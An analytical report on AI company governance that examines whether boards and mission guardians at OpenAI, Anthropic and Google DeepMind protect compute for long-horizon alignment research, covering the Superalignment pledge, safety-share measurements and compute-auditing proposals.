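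On safety and security issues, the company's directors must also consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. If cutting alignment compute counts as such an issue, a director could not defend the cut by pointing to next quarter's revenue. OpenAI hasn't published its definition of a safety and security issue. Even under a broad definition, directors could still argue that the mission itself requires a better model first. The rule also doesn't apply to a research leader who refuses a request for compute.

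### Why a veto over releases doesn't fund research

When the committee blocks a release, executives want to satisfy it quickly. They can do this by testing the blocked model more and improving its safeguards, which requires chips that would otherwise be used for other work.

Suppose the committee asks for a test that takes 30 days on the testers' 1,000 chips, or 10 days on 3,000, before a release that would earn $20 million a day. Borrowing 2,000 chips from a long-horizon alignment team would bring the release forward by 20 days and earn the company $400 million more. Few executives would refuse that trade. With six such releases a year, the team would lose most of its chips for 60 days. The committee's veto would then have increased safety work overall but reduced long-horizon alignment work.

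The committee also gets leverage from its power to hold back a particular model's release. Research on systems that are four years away has no release to hold back, so the committee can't use that leverage if the research stops.

The committee could try to withhold approval of a release until executives funded a four-year research programme. Its known authority makes this difficult. It can require "mitigation measures", but research on models that don't exist yet would do little to reduce the risks of the model under review. Its approval right also covers safety practices in "model development", which might include research planning, but the 2024 document that defines its authority isn't public. Executives would also find it hard to believe a threat to hold back a model that the committee considered safe, because the delay itself could harm the mission.

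The veto can still help research that produces useful results within a few releases. If executives expect the committee to ask for better evidence that a model isn't hiding its goals, they have a reason to fund methods that would provide it. The committee could also encourage longer-term research by telling executives now what evidence it will want in two years, but it would have to keep to those demands even if its members had changed by then.

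### What the attorneys general can enforce

OpenAI has outside enforcers that an ordinary public benefit corporation lacks. Because the Foundation is a charity, Delaware's attorney general represents its beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. Either party to the California memorandum can take a dispute over it to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the memorandum without the state's consent.

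Courts could enforce the specific promises most easily. If OpenAI took away the committee's power to halt releases, a judge could compare that with the memorandum's text. A cut to alignment compute would break no specific promise, so an attorney general would have to argue that the Foundation's directors had breached their duty to the mission by allowing it. Not For Private Gain says the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the Foundation's directors failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission. Proving such a failure from a research budget would be very hard.

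The attorneys general may help alignment teams more by asking questions. Senior company staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations. At each meeting, the attorney general's office could ask how much compute the alignment teams were due and how much they received, but whether it has done so is not public.

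The company must also publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year, but it had not published the first by September 2026. Not For Private Gain asked for figures on the resources that the company gives the safety committee, but its list of eight topics didn't include resources for alignment research. The coalition was checking compliance with the agreements, which contain no promise about research.

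### Two boards with mostly the same members

Nine of the Foundation's eleven board members also sit on the company's board. OpenAI says in *Our structure* that the overlap keeps the mission and commercial success together and avoids "fragmented governance".

The best argument for having the two boards overlap is that it keeps the Foundation's directors informed. Most of them read the company's board papers and can question its executives in the same meeting, while Anthropic's trustees learn about their company through notices, requests and conversations with executives. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the overlap raises the chance that the party with formal authority understands what it is deciding. If the company's board ordered a quarterly report on alignment compute, nearly all of the Foundation's directors would receive it automatically.

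The objection is that these directors have to judge themselves. Suppose Kolter and Christiano concluded that the whole company board had neglected alignment research and should be replaced. They would need six of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board, so at least four would have to come from the people they wanted to replace. Not For Private Gain argues that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them does almost nothing except protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

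Robert Weissman, another critic, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about delayed models is evidence against the strongest version of that claim, but it doesn't show that the full board would overrule the company on anything else.

Many of the directors also have commercial ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six among the ten who served before Christiano joined. Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs one that is a major OpenAI customer. The example in the *OpenAI Report Card* most relevant to resource allocation is a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares. Such ties give directors a personal interest in how much OpenAI buys and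 from whom, though they don't prove that anyone made a bad decision.

The Foundation has a large stake in OpenAI's success. Its shares were worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, so a product delay that lowered their value by 1% would cost it about $2 billion, or twice the minimum it planned to spend in a year. It will also receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Anthropic's trustees have no such interest in Anthropic's share price. A rich foundation can pay for more good work, but its directors could use that work as a reason to put products first.

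The argument that shared directors are better informed seems weaker than the argument that separate directors are more independent. OpenAI already gives Kolter the company's board papers without making him a company director. It could give the same access to several more people who served only on the Foundation's board. They would be as well informed as the shared directors but wouldn't have to judge themselves.

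### Changes before a stock market listing

OpenAI submitted a confidential registration statement in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In July it added the chief executives of two banks that are its customers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected the appointments with a possible listing in 2027.

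In September the company ruled out going public in 2026, and Altman cited concerns about AI safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Both attorneys general had required the Foundation to have a second director with no seat on the company's board by late October, and Christiano's appointment in September met that condition.

A stock market listing would not necessarily weaken the Foundation's control. Bracy (2026) notes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint directors through its Class N stock. Selling the shares would reduce the Foundation's interest in profit, but it would also make its directors easier to remove, because investors would then need only two-thirds of the votes to remove one.

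OpenAI would need the Foundation's written approval to give its founders a special share that elects directors, as Anthropic did. The Foundation could also give up its Class N stock, but it would have to notify California's attorney general 21 days before any change of control. The state has no automatic veto, but it can hire experts at the Foundation's expense and go to court.

Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will remain in force after the company goes public. As of September, it knew of no amendments to the company's legal charter. A public registration statement from OpenAI might answer several of these questions, as Anthropic's did.

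The table covers the same decisions as the Anthropic table. It is again based on the assumption that OpenAI follows usual practice on annual budgets and large contracts.

| Decision | Who proposes it | Who approves it | Who can block it | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | Probably Foundation directors or the company's nominating committee | The Foundation | Nobody beforehand, although two-thirds of shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in 12 months | Whether anyone asks candidates about alignment research |
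| Chief executive | Directors | A majority of the company's board | A majority of the company's board, or the Foundation by replacing directors | Who might succeed Altman |
| Annual budget | The chief executive and chief financial officer | Normally the company's board | A majority of the company's board | How much compute each research team is due |
| Large compute contracts | Executives | Normally the company's board | A majority of the company's board, before the company signs | Whether directors with a stake in a supplier take part |
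| Safety policy | Probably executives and safety staff | Probably the company, subject to the safety committee's approval right | The safety committee, if its approval right covers the change | The contract that defines the approval right |
| Team budgets | Research teams | Research leaders and top executives | The company's board, if it chooses to step in | What teams requested, what they received and when |

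## What happened to OpenAI's promise of computing power for alignment

In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board could legally fire the chief executive and set any budget in the company. That July, OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its compute to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Less than a year later, it broke up the team that led this work. The case is the best public evidence of how managers treat long-term alignment research when a board charged with protecting the company's mission has full formal control over them.

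### The pledge and its arithmetic

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. OpenAI said it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

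Many people understood the promise to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. The South China Morning Post, for example, described the project as taking up that share. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The words "secured to date" make the promise much smaller, because OpenAI's capacity was growing quickly. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of compute for the first year, and its annual capacity then tripled each year. Over four years it would have 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units. The table uses these invented numbers to compare possible readings of the promise. The yearly columns give the share of that year's compute.

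| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units in all, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 units (0.5%) |
| 20 units in all, with 17 in year 4 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 units (0.5%) |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 units (2%) |
| A fifth of all compute | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 units (20%) |

Most casual readers probably thought OpenAI was promising a fifth of all its compute, but that is the only one of these readings that its words don't fit. The team didn't know which reading was right. A person familiar with its work told Kahn that nobody ever explained whether the promise meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

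It is also unclear what "secured" covers. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and another 200 on order, a one-time 20% would be 60 units if the order counted and 20 if it did not.

OpenAI was also vague about who would receive the compute. It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. It said the new team's work was in addition to existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. So a reader could fairly conclude that the compute was for alignment research on future systems, wherever in the company it took place, and not for ordinary safety work on products.

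### What the team received

The most important on-the-record statement comes from Leike, who posted after resigning in May 2024 that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder and harder to do. He gave no figures and didn't say who had refused the team compute. Altman and Brockman thanked him publicly, and the parts of their reply that Kahn quotes don't dispute the shortage.

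Everything more specific comes from anonymous sources. About six of them told Kahn that the team, which had about 25 members at the end, never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They also described the quarterly budgets, the routine refusals of extra "flex" compute, and McGrew's and Murati's roles in those refusals.

Kahn's six sources feared losing their jobs or their OpenAI shares. The fear was reasonable, because at the time the company made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised it. But outsiders can't tell which of the six had seen budget documents and which had only heard complaints. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

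Kahn's sources said the team had requests for compute refused, and one said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Managers could still argue that a new team needs time before it can use so much hardware well, and a fifth of OpenAI's compute would have been an extraordinary amount for 25 people. But this defence would be stronger if the team had left chips unused.

According to Tech Brew, a 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz found that the team got only about 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. Farrow and Marantz may have spoken to some of the same people as Kahn, so their report isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

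In the example, 1–2% of the first year's compute is 1 to 2 units. The team would have received 5 units under an even split and 20 under an annual 20%, so OpenAI fell well short on either reading. But OpenAI would have been on schedule if it planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year. The old hardware also fits the wording, because compute secured by July 2023 becomes the company's oldest as newer chips arrive.

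The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI can still keep the pledge in its narrowest form. If alignment research has received only 2 of its 20 units so far, OpenAI could supply the other 18 in the final year with about 0.7% of that year's compute. Researchers who had hoped to solve the problem by 2027 would then get most of their compute with little time left to use it. The promise was so loose that managers could refuse nearly every request for years without clearly breaking it.

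### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four months after the pledge, the board dismissed Altman. Sutskever, a director and the team's co-leader, gave him the news. Employees rebelled, and Altman soon returned with a revamped board. Fortune (2023) reported that investors led by Microsoft had pushed for the changes.

The directors gave reasons for the dismissal other than a shortage of chips, although one director who voted for it led a team that was short of them. Several directors testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich insiders.

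Helen Toner, a former director, said Altman's dismissal had no single cause. She described a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. Another former director, Natasha McCauley, said the board had "real doubts" that it could trust what Altman told it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Altman called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal". He testified that the board gave little justification beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming, Quartz (2026) reported.

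None of these reasons concerns the division of compute, and the timing also counts against a connection. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. His concerns therefore began in November 2022 or earlier, more than seven months before OpenAI's pledge. Refused requests for chips may have added to his distrust but can't have started it.

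The trial was not designed to establish whether the safety team got its compute, and the verdict doesn't settle it. The Gleaner (2026) reported that the judge warned lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, so they had little reason to ask about one team's chips. The jury sided with OpenAI and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The independent review of the allegations against Altman might have helped, but Tech Brew says The New Yorker found that it never produced a written report.

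There is better evidence that the dismissal affected the team's compute. Sutskever lost his board seat and never returned to work, although he didn't formally leave OpenAI until May 2024. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. Five of them said the shortage worsened after November.

One source disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, even Sutskever, as both chief scientist and a director, had not been able to get the team the compute it needed. The two accounts are partly compatible, since an early shortage can get worse. Losing Sutskever may not have been the only cause of the shortage, because OpenAI also needed chips for its products.

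Sutskever gave a different reason for leaving the company. He said in an October 2025 deposition that he "had a big new vision", according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*.

The directors believed the chief executive was misleading them, but they still couldn't make his dismissal last. A board that knows this is even less likely to dismiss a chief executive over one team's computing power.

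### Why full formal control did not help

Until November 2023, Sutskever sat on the board and could have told the other directors exactly how much computing power his team had requested and received. A majority of directors could then have ordered executives to provide more. It is not publicly known whether he raised the matter with them. He may have preferred to settle it with other executives, and he may also have thought it was too early to complain after only one or two quarterly budgets.

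The board then lost that source. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on AI safety, testified that she worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors. The nonprofit may also have had few staff who could investigate. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he wasn't aware of any full-time employees there before March 2026, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*, though as an outsider he might not have known.

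David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, told the jury that a nonprofit's board oversees its officers and doesn't manage the organisation. By that standard, it wasn't the job of OpenAI's directors to rule on individual requests for flex compute, but they could have asked whether the company was keeping a public promise, which is ordinary oversight. When one of OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology, he replied that he didn't need that knowledge to evaluate a board's responsibilities.

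The pledge didn't specify an amount of computing power for any particular year, so the directors had no figure to check it against. It also didn't name anyone to check the figures or set a penalty for falling short. People who want binding rules on research budgets can therefore argue that it was never a real rule. Their opponents can reply that managers who refused so many requests would have found ways around a stricter rule too. OpenAI never tried a stricter rule, so its experience can't settle the argument.

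If Kahn's sources are right, full formal control isn't always enough to protect long-horizon research. But a single case can't establish how often such control fails, or how the research would have fared without the nonprofit. An ordinary company might never have created the Superalignment team or promised it computing power.

### How the promise changed in 2024

In the summer of 2024, five United States senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the 20% promise and, if not, what percentage of its compute it was giving to safety research, according to the letter published by Senator Schatz's office. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise over multiple years, NDTV reported. A day later, Altman posted that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

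The 2023 promise was for superintelligence alignment, while the 2024 version covered safety in general, which could include testing a product before release. Altman also left out that the promise applied only to compute secured by July 2023, although the company's letter kept this limit. In the example, his post, taken literally, promised 800 units instead of 20.

OpenAI was right that the compute had never belonged to the Superalignment team alone, since it had said in 2023 that many teams would contribute. But counting all safety work toward the promise is much harder to reconcile with the original announcement, in which OpenAI treated the safety of current products as separate.

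The broader definition makes the promise very easy to keep. Constantin reported that OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, which matches the pledge's 20% only by coincidence. If the definition includes this monitoring, monitoring 100 units of training would use 20 units, enough to fulfill the whole pledge on its narrowest reading. In the fourth year of the example, those 100 units would be less than 4% of OpenAI's compute.

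### Safety teams after Superalignment

OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team in May 2024 and told the remaining members that it was reassigning them within the company. Some may have continued similar research elsewhere, but OpenAI no longer had a team whose compute anyone could compare with the promise.

Campbell's own team was next. It was called AGI Readiness, and it studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She testified that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving the team. Its members could look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw no opportunity to focus on the work she wanted to do, and she left. (The Mendocino Voice's report of her testimony also puts the end of Superalignment in late 2024, but Kahn had reported it that May.)

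Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that commercial AI products need computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". By contrast, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company sought much more compute early on because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. Managers who believe this can see using chips for the next model as serving the mission, even when an alignment team goes without them.

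The Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models, is a less clear case. OpenAI denies a report that it disbanded the team in July 2026. But according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI said that the leaders of this work all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The arrangement may bring risk experts closer to the people who build the models, but directors may have to add up parts of several teams' budgets to find out what resources the work receives.

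Reorganisations are weak evidence of how much research a company does. When The New Yorker asked to speak with OpenAI researchers working on existential safety, a company representative seemed confused and said, "That's not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew. But in September 2026, Pachocki called alignment the core problem in AI research and wrote that OpenAI invests heavily in it. One of the company's three main priorities is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. This closely resembles the Superalignment team's original plan. Pachocki didn't say how much compute the work receives.

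OpenAI's managers have also given up compute for safety when the danger was immediate. In August 2026, the company announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

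OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the change. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its upcoming Astra model might be good enough at hacking to reach the company's "critical" risk level. Both dangers came from models OpenAI had already built, whereas the Superalignment team had wanted chips to prepare for models that didn't exist yet.

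## How much goes to safety research, and whether a board could tell

OpenAI's promise set no yearly amount for its directors to check, and outsiders still don't know exactly how much compute the Superalignment team received. In September 2026 Anthropic published one of the few relevant figures from a leading AI company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute.

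### Anthropic's measurement

Anthropic released the figures a few days after Dario Amodei called on the leading companies to coordinate a slowdown (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). A slowdown would require a way to check what each company was doing, and Anthropic argued that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. So the figures were mainly a tool for tracking the pace of AI development, though EconoTimes reported that Anthropic also discussed reserving resources for safety work.

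The compute estimate covers 13 to 20 July 2026. About 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development in that period went to safety research, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Within AI-driven research, the safety share was about 12%. (EconoTimes appears to have misread the 12% as AI-driven research's share of all research compute.)

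If AI-driven research used a fifth of research compute, AI-driven safety work would account for 2.4 of the 6 percentage points. The other 3.6 points would come from the remaining four-fifths, where the safety share would be only 4.5%, compared with 12% in AI-driven research. One possible reason for the gap is that large training runs, which use many chips, count as ordinary research.

Anthropic calls the 6% conservative because it doesn't include work that improves both safety and capability, or a separate pool of compute that runs safety classifiers, the models that screen for misuse. Anthropic added that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share doesn't directly measure the company's effort on safety.

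That last point is reasonable, since fifty researchers running small experiments may need fewer chips than one training run. But a team would also use little compute if it couldn't get the chips it needed, and the 6% figure doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

The figure also covers safety research as a whole. Anthropic could probably break it down by type, judging by how it measured AI's role in its research. It sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. The most detailed level had 378 categories, which should be enough to tell release testing from long-horizon alignment research. Claude studied how the company carries out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how much of it AI does. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February.

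### What the 6% is a percentage of

If safety work gets 6% of research compute, and research takes half of a company's compute, safety work gets 3% of the whole. Epoch AI estimates that research made up about 60% of Anthropic's 2025 spending on research and serving customers, which would make safety's share 3.6%. If a third of the safety work were long-horizon alignment research, that research would get about 1.2% of the company's compute.

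*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example that can be used to compare several totals. The company in it uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 21% for serving customers, 4% for safeguard classifiers and 4% for other research, and leaves 7% idle. The table counts the "other research" as safety research, which is generous because some of it might be product development.

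| What counts as safety | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Other research | All compute | 4% |
| Other research | All compute except idle chips | 4.3% |
| Other research | Research compute | 5.9% |
| Other research and classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Other research and classifiers | Research compute and classifiers | 11.1% |

The company could truthfully publish any of these. Which one executives choose matters less to a board than whether they use the same one every quarter, because otherwise a fall in the share could reflect a change in measurement rather than in allocation.

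### Why one week says little about long-horizon research

The July figure is a snapshot, and the safety teams' share of compute can change even when the amount they use doesn't. If they use 6 units every week, their share is 10% when all research uses 60 units and 4% when a big training run pushes the total to 150. An average over a quarter would smooth out much of this variation, and an average over a year would be better still.

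A board also needs to know the amount of compute that goes to safety research, because the share alone hides growth in the total. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that as AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. If research compute doubled while the safety share fell from 6% to 4%, safety teams would still have a third more compute than before, but their work might fall behind the systems it is supposed to make safe.

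It needs staff numbers too. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If alignment research works in a similar way, doubling a team's chips speeds up its progress by about 37%, and doubling both chips and staff doubles the speed. The exponents may be quite different for alignment, but Tadepalli is probably still right that a team needs both researchers with ideas worth testing and the compute to test them.

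### Figures from other companies

Comparable figures are hard to find. *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published eleven days before Anthropic's measurements, describes how much faster the company's researchers work. They use coding agents throughout the day, write more code and run more experiments. People still set the research priorities, so faster research is not evidence of more alignment research.

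The 1–2% reported for OpenAI's Superalignment team is one team's share of the company's total compute, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 6%. OpenAI's 20% for safety monitoring is even less comparable. Constantin reported that the monitoring covers OpenAI's riskiest work and that the company won't bill customers for it. OpenAI therefore has to absorb the cost, which could leave fewer chips for all research, including alignment.

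Staff and publication counts can mislead a board that uses them to judge how much goes to safety research. A safety team's headcount still includes researchers whom the company has temporarily moved to a product release. Papers appear months or years after the work, so a team could lose most of its chips in January and still publish steadily until December. Publication counts may also favour small experiments, since a team that can't get compute for an ambitious project can still write up several small ones.

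Records of how researchers spend their time would be more useful. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a proposal for tracking AI's role in AI research, recommends such records among other measures. A company that kept them could see that an alignment researcher had spent three days a week on release testing, even if the organisation chart hadn't changed.

### Google DeepMind as a comparison

Google DeepMind might seem to offer a test of whether guardians matter, because it doesn't have one. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind later sought more independence but didn't get it. It is now part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, where no trust or nonprofit chooses the directors.

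Even perfect figures for the share of compute each company gives to alignment research wouldn't settle whether guardians protect that research, and Google DeepMind has no well-known figure like Anthropic's. If guardians do protect it, one would expect Google DeepMind, which has no guardian, to give it a smaller share than Anthropic and OpenAI do. But suppose the shares were 6% at Anthropic, 5% at Google DeepMind and 2% at OpenAI. The two companies with guardians would average 4%, less than Google DeepMind, but they would also differ from each other by more than either differs from Google DeepMind.

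These companies differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of a guardian. Alphabet can pay for research from its advertising profits, and it designs many of its own chips. The companies' founders had different ideas about safety from the start. The companies also compete for the same alignment researchers, so if a guardian made Anthropic more generous, Google DeepMind might have to spend more to keep its staff. The guardian would then have increased alignment research at both companies, and the comparison would show no effect.

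Changes within one company are more informative. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*. If alignment research lost compute after the move, that would be some evidence that Hassabis had been protecting it. Both this test and a comparison of Anthropic's budgets before and after the Trust gained its board majority need figures from before the change, which is a good reason to collect them early.

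### Logging and auditing compute

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen published a four-step proposal for verifying that AI companies have moved compute away from capabilities research.

1. **Log every workload.** The company keeps a database of all its compute in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). The entry for a research job records its owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents it started. When customers or staff use a model, the entry records which model it was and whether the output feeds into training.
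2. **Classify and add up.** The company converts different chips into a common unit and estimates how many are idle. AI systems and people sort the workloads into capabilities and non-capabilities work.
3. **Publish the result.** Every two weeks, for example, the company publishes the split, its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, which it picks at random with a higher chance for those that use more compute.
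4. **Have an outsider check it.** A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

Outsiders could learn something about alignment research from the random sample. If long-horizon work took 20% of non-capabilities compute, about six of the 30 projects should be long-horizon. If it took only 2%, the chance of seeing none would be better than even. A single disclosure could therefore mislead, but after a year of them outsiders could fairly easily tell a substantial programme from a token one.

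The classification is less helpful. Dean and Larsen count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even when it also improves safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) defend this kind of bias because they would rather label harmless work as capabilities work than miss something that speeds up AI. They treat activities that need little compute as negligible.

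This makes sense for slowing AI down, because a company will try to disguise capabilities research as something else. It also makes sense for a minimum safety share, because managers have the same temptation. It is much less suited to a board looking for neglected alignment research. Some of the best alignment work may also make models more useful, and some of it is cheap. A director who read only the published split could miss both kinds. The non-capabilities category can also include narrow product development, so it could grow while alignment research shrank.

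Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. (The match with Anthropic's 6% is a coincidence.) In their example of a slowdown, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and an error of six percentage points would hardly obscure that change.

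In the example without a slowdown, non-capabilities research is only 4% of compute, so the same error, at six percentage points, would be larger than the whole category. Even if the 6% is a relative error in the 66%, it comes to about four points, as much as all the non-capabilities research. An audit could therefore be accurate enough to enforce a slowdown but not accurate enough to show that an alignment team had lost half its chips.

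Dean and Larsen are particularly worried that a company could misclassify capabilities research or use compute outside the system. Using outside compute would also distort the safety share. If the company in their example moved half its research compute outside the system, all of it from capabilities work, safety's share of the remaining research compute would double from 5.9% to 11.8% without any increase in the compute used for safety.

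To discourage false reports, Dean and Larsen recommend that companies publish the figures through channels where misreporting carries a penalty. They would start with the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53, and later move to financial disclosures or direct regulation. They expect companies to do a lot of internal checking as a result, because the chief executive and board "may want to be really sure they aren't lying". This checking could help an alignment team more than the published numbers, since directors answerable for a figure have a reason to ask where it came from.

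A board can use such a database without waiting for a law or a public audit. The board could ask for all the research entries owned by alignment staff, along with the type of chip each job ran on, and learn within a day or so whether those teams had been working on old hardware.

The main gap is that a log records only the jobs that ran. It omits experiments that a research leader refused and those that a researcher never proposed because the last three had been refused. If a team asked for 5% of the company's compute and used 1%, the log would show only the 1%.

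### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Evaluators with access to a company's staff and internal records could fill some of that gap. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent test of how much such evaluators can tell the public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

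Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published assessment, and METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether the findings depended on the missing information. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

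So readers know what METR concluded and roughly what they are missing, but they can't check much of the reasoning. This matters because METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain. According to Tadepalli, METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself, while Tadepalli's own estimate, which allows for growth in research compute, is less than half. Better public figures on that compute would help settle the disagreement.

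Anthropic would have a weaker case for redacting figures on delays and refusals, because a competitor would learn almost nothing about training a better model from reading that an alignment team had waited eleven weeks for chips. Total compute by project is more sensitive, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that companies could share some metrics only with governments or outside auditors, and there is no obvious reason a mission guardian couldn't receive them too.

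Evaluators also have to examine whether safety research has enough resources. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These assessments could be excellent and still miss an under-resourced research team, because a company's current models might behave well and its monitoring might work even if it had stopped preparing for later models.

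Anthropic's plans come closer to addressing resources. It intends to bring in evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and have them monitor key metrics such as those it published in September, which include compute allocation. If the evaluators reported long-horizon alignment research separately, outsiders would get an independent check on it. The Trust could also ask the evaluators to brief the trustees on whatever they can't publish.

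### A one-page report for the board

Directors need only a few numbers that would look different if executives were depriving long-horizon alignment research of resources. They don't need all the logs. In the invented example below, "alignment teams" means only teams that do long-horizon work, so that a surge in release testing can't make them look better resourced.

| Measure, this quarter | Alignment teams | Other research teams | Alignment teams a year ago |
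|---|---|---|---|
| Compute requests made | 20 | 160 | 18 |
| Requests refused | 9 (45%) | 32 (20%) | 4 (22%) |
| Approved compute that arrived on time | 70% | 95% | 92% |
| Delivered compute that the teams used | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Typical wait between approval and start | 11 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Unfilled posts | 6 of 20 | 40 of 400 | 2 of 20 |
| Researchers transferred to other teams | 3 of 17 | 12 of 372 | 1 of 19 |
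| Working time lent to other projects | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| Wait for access to the newest model | 14 weeks | None | 2 weeks |

The column for other research teams matters most, because a chip shortage should affect everyone. Here the alignment teams are waiting almost four times as long as other research teams, and executives would have to explain why.

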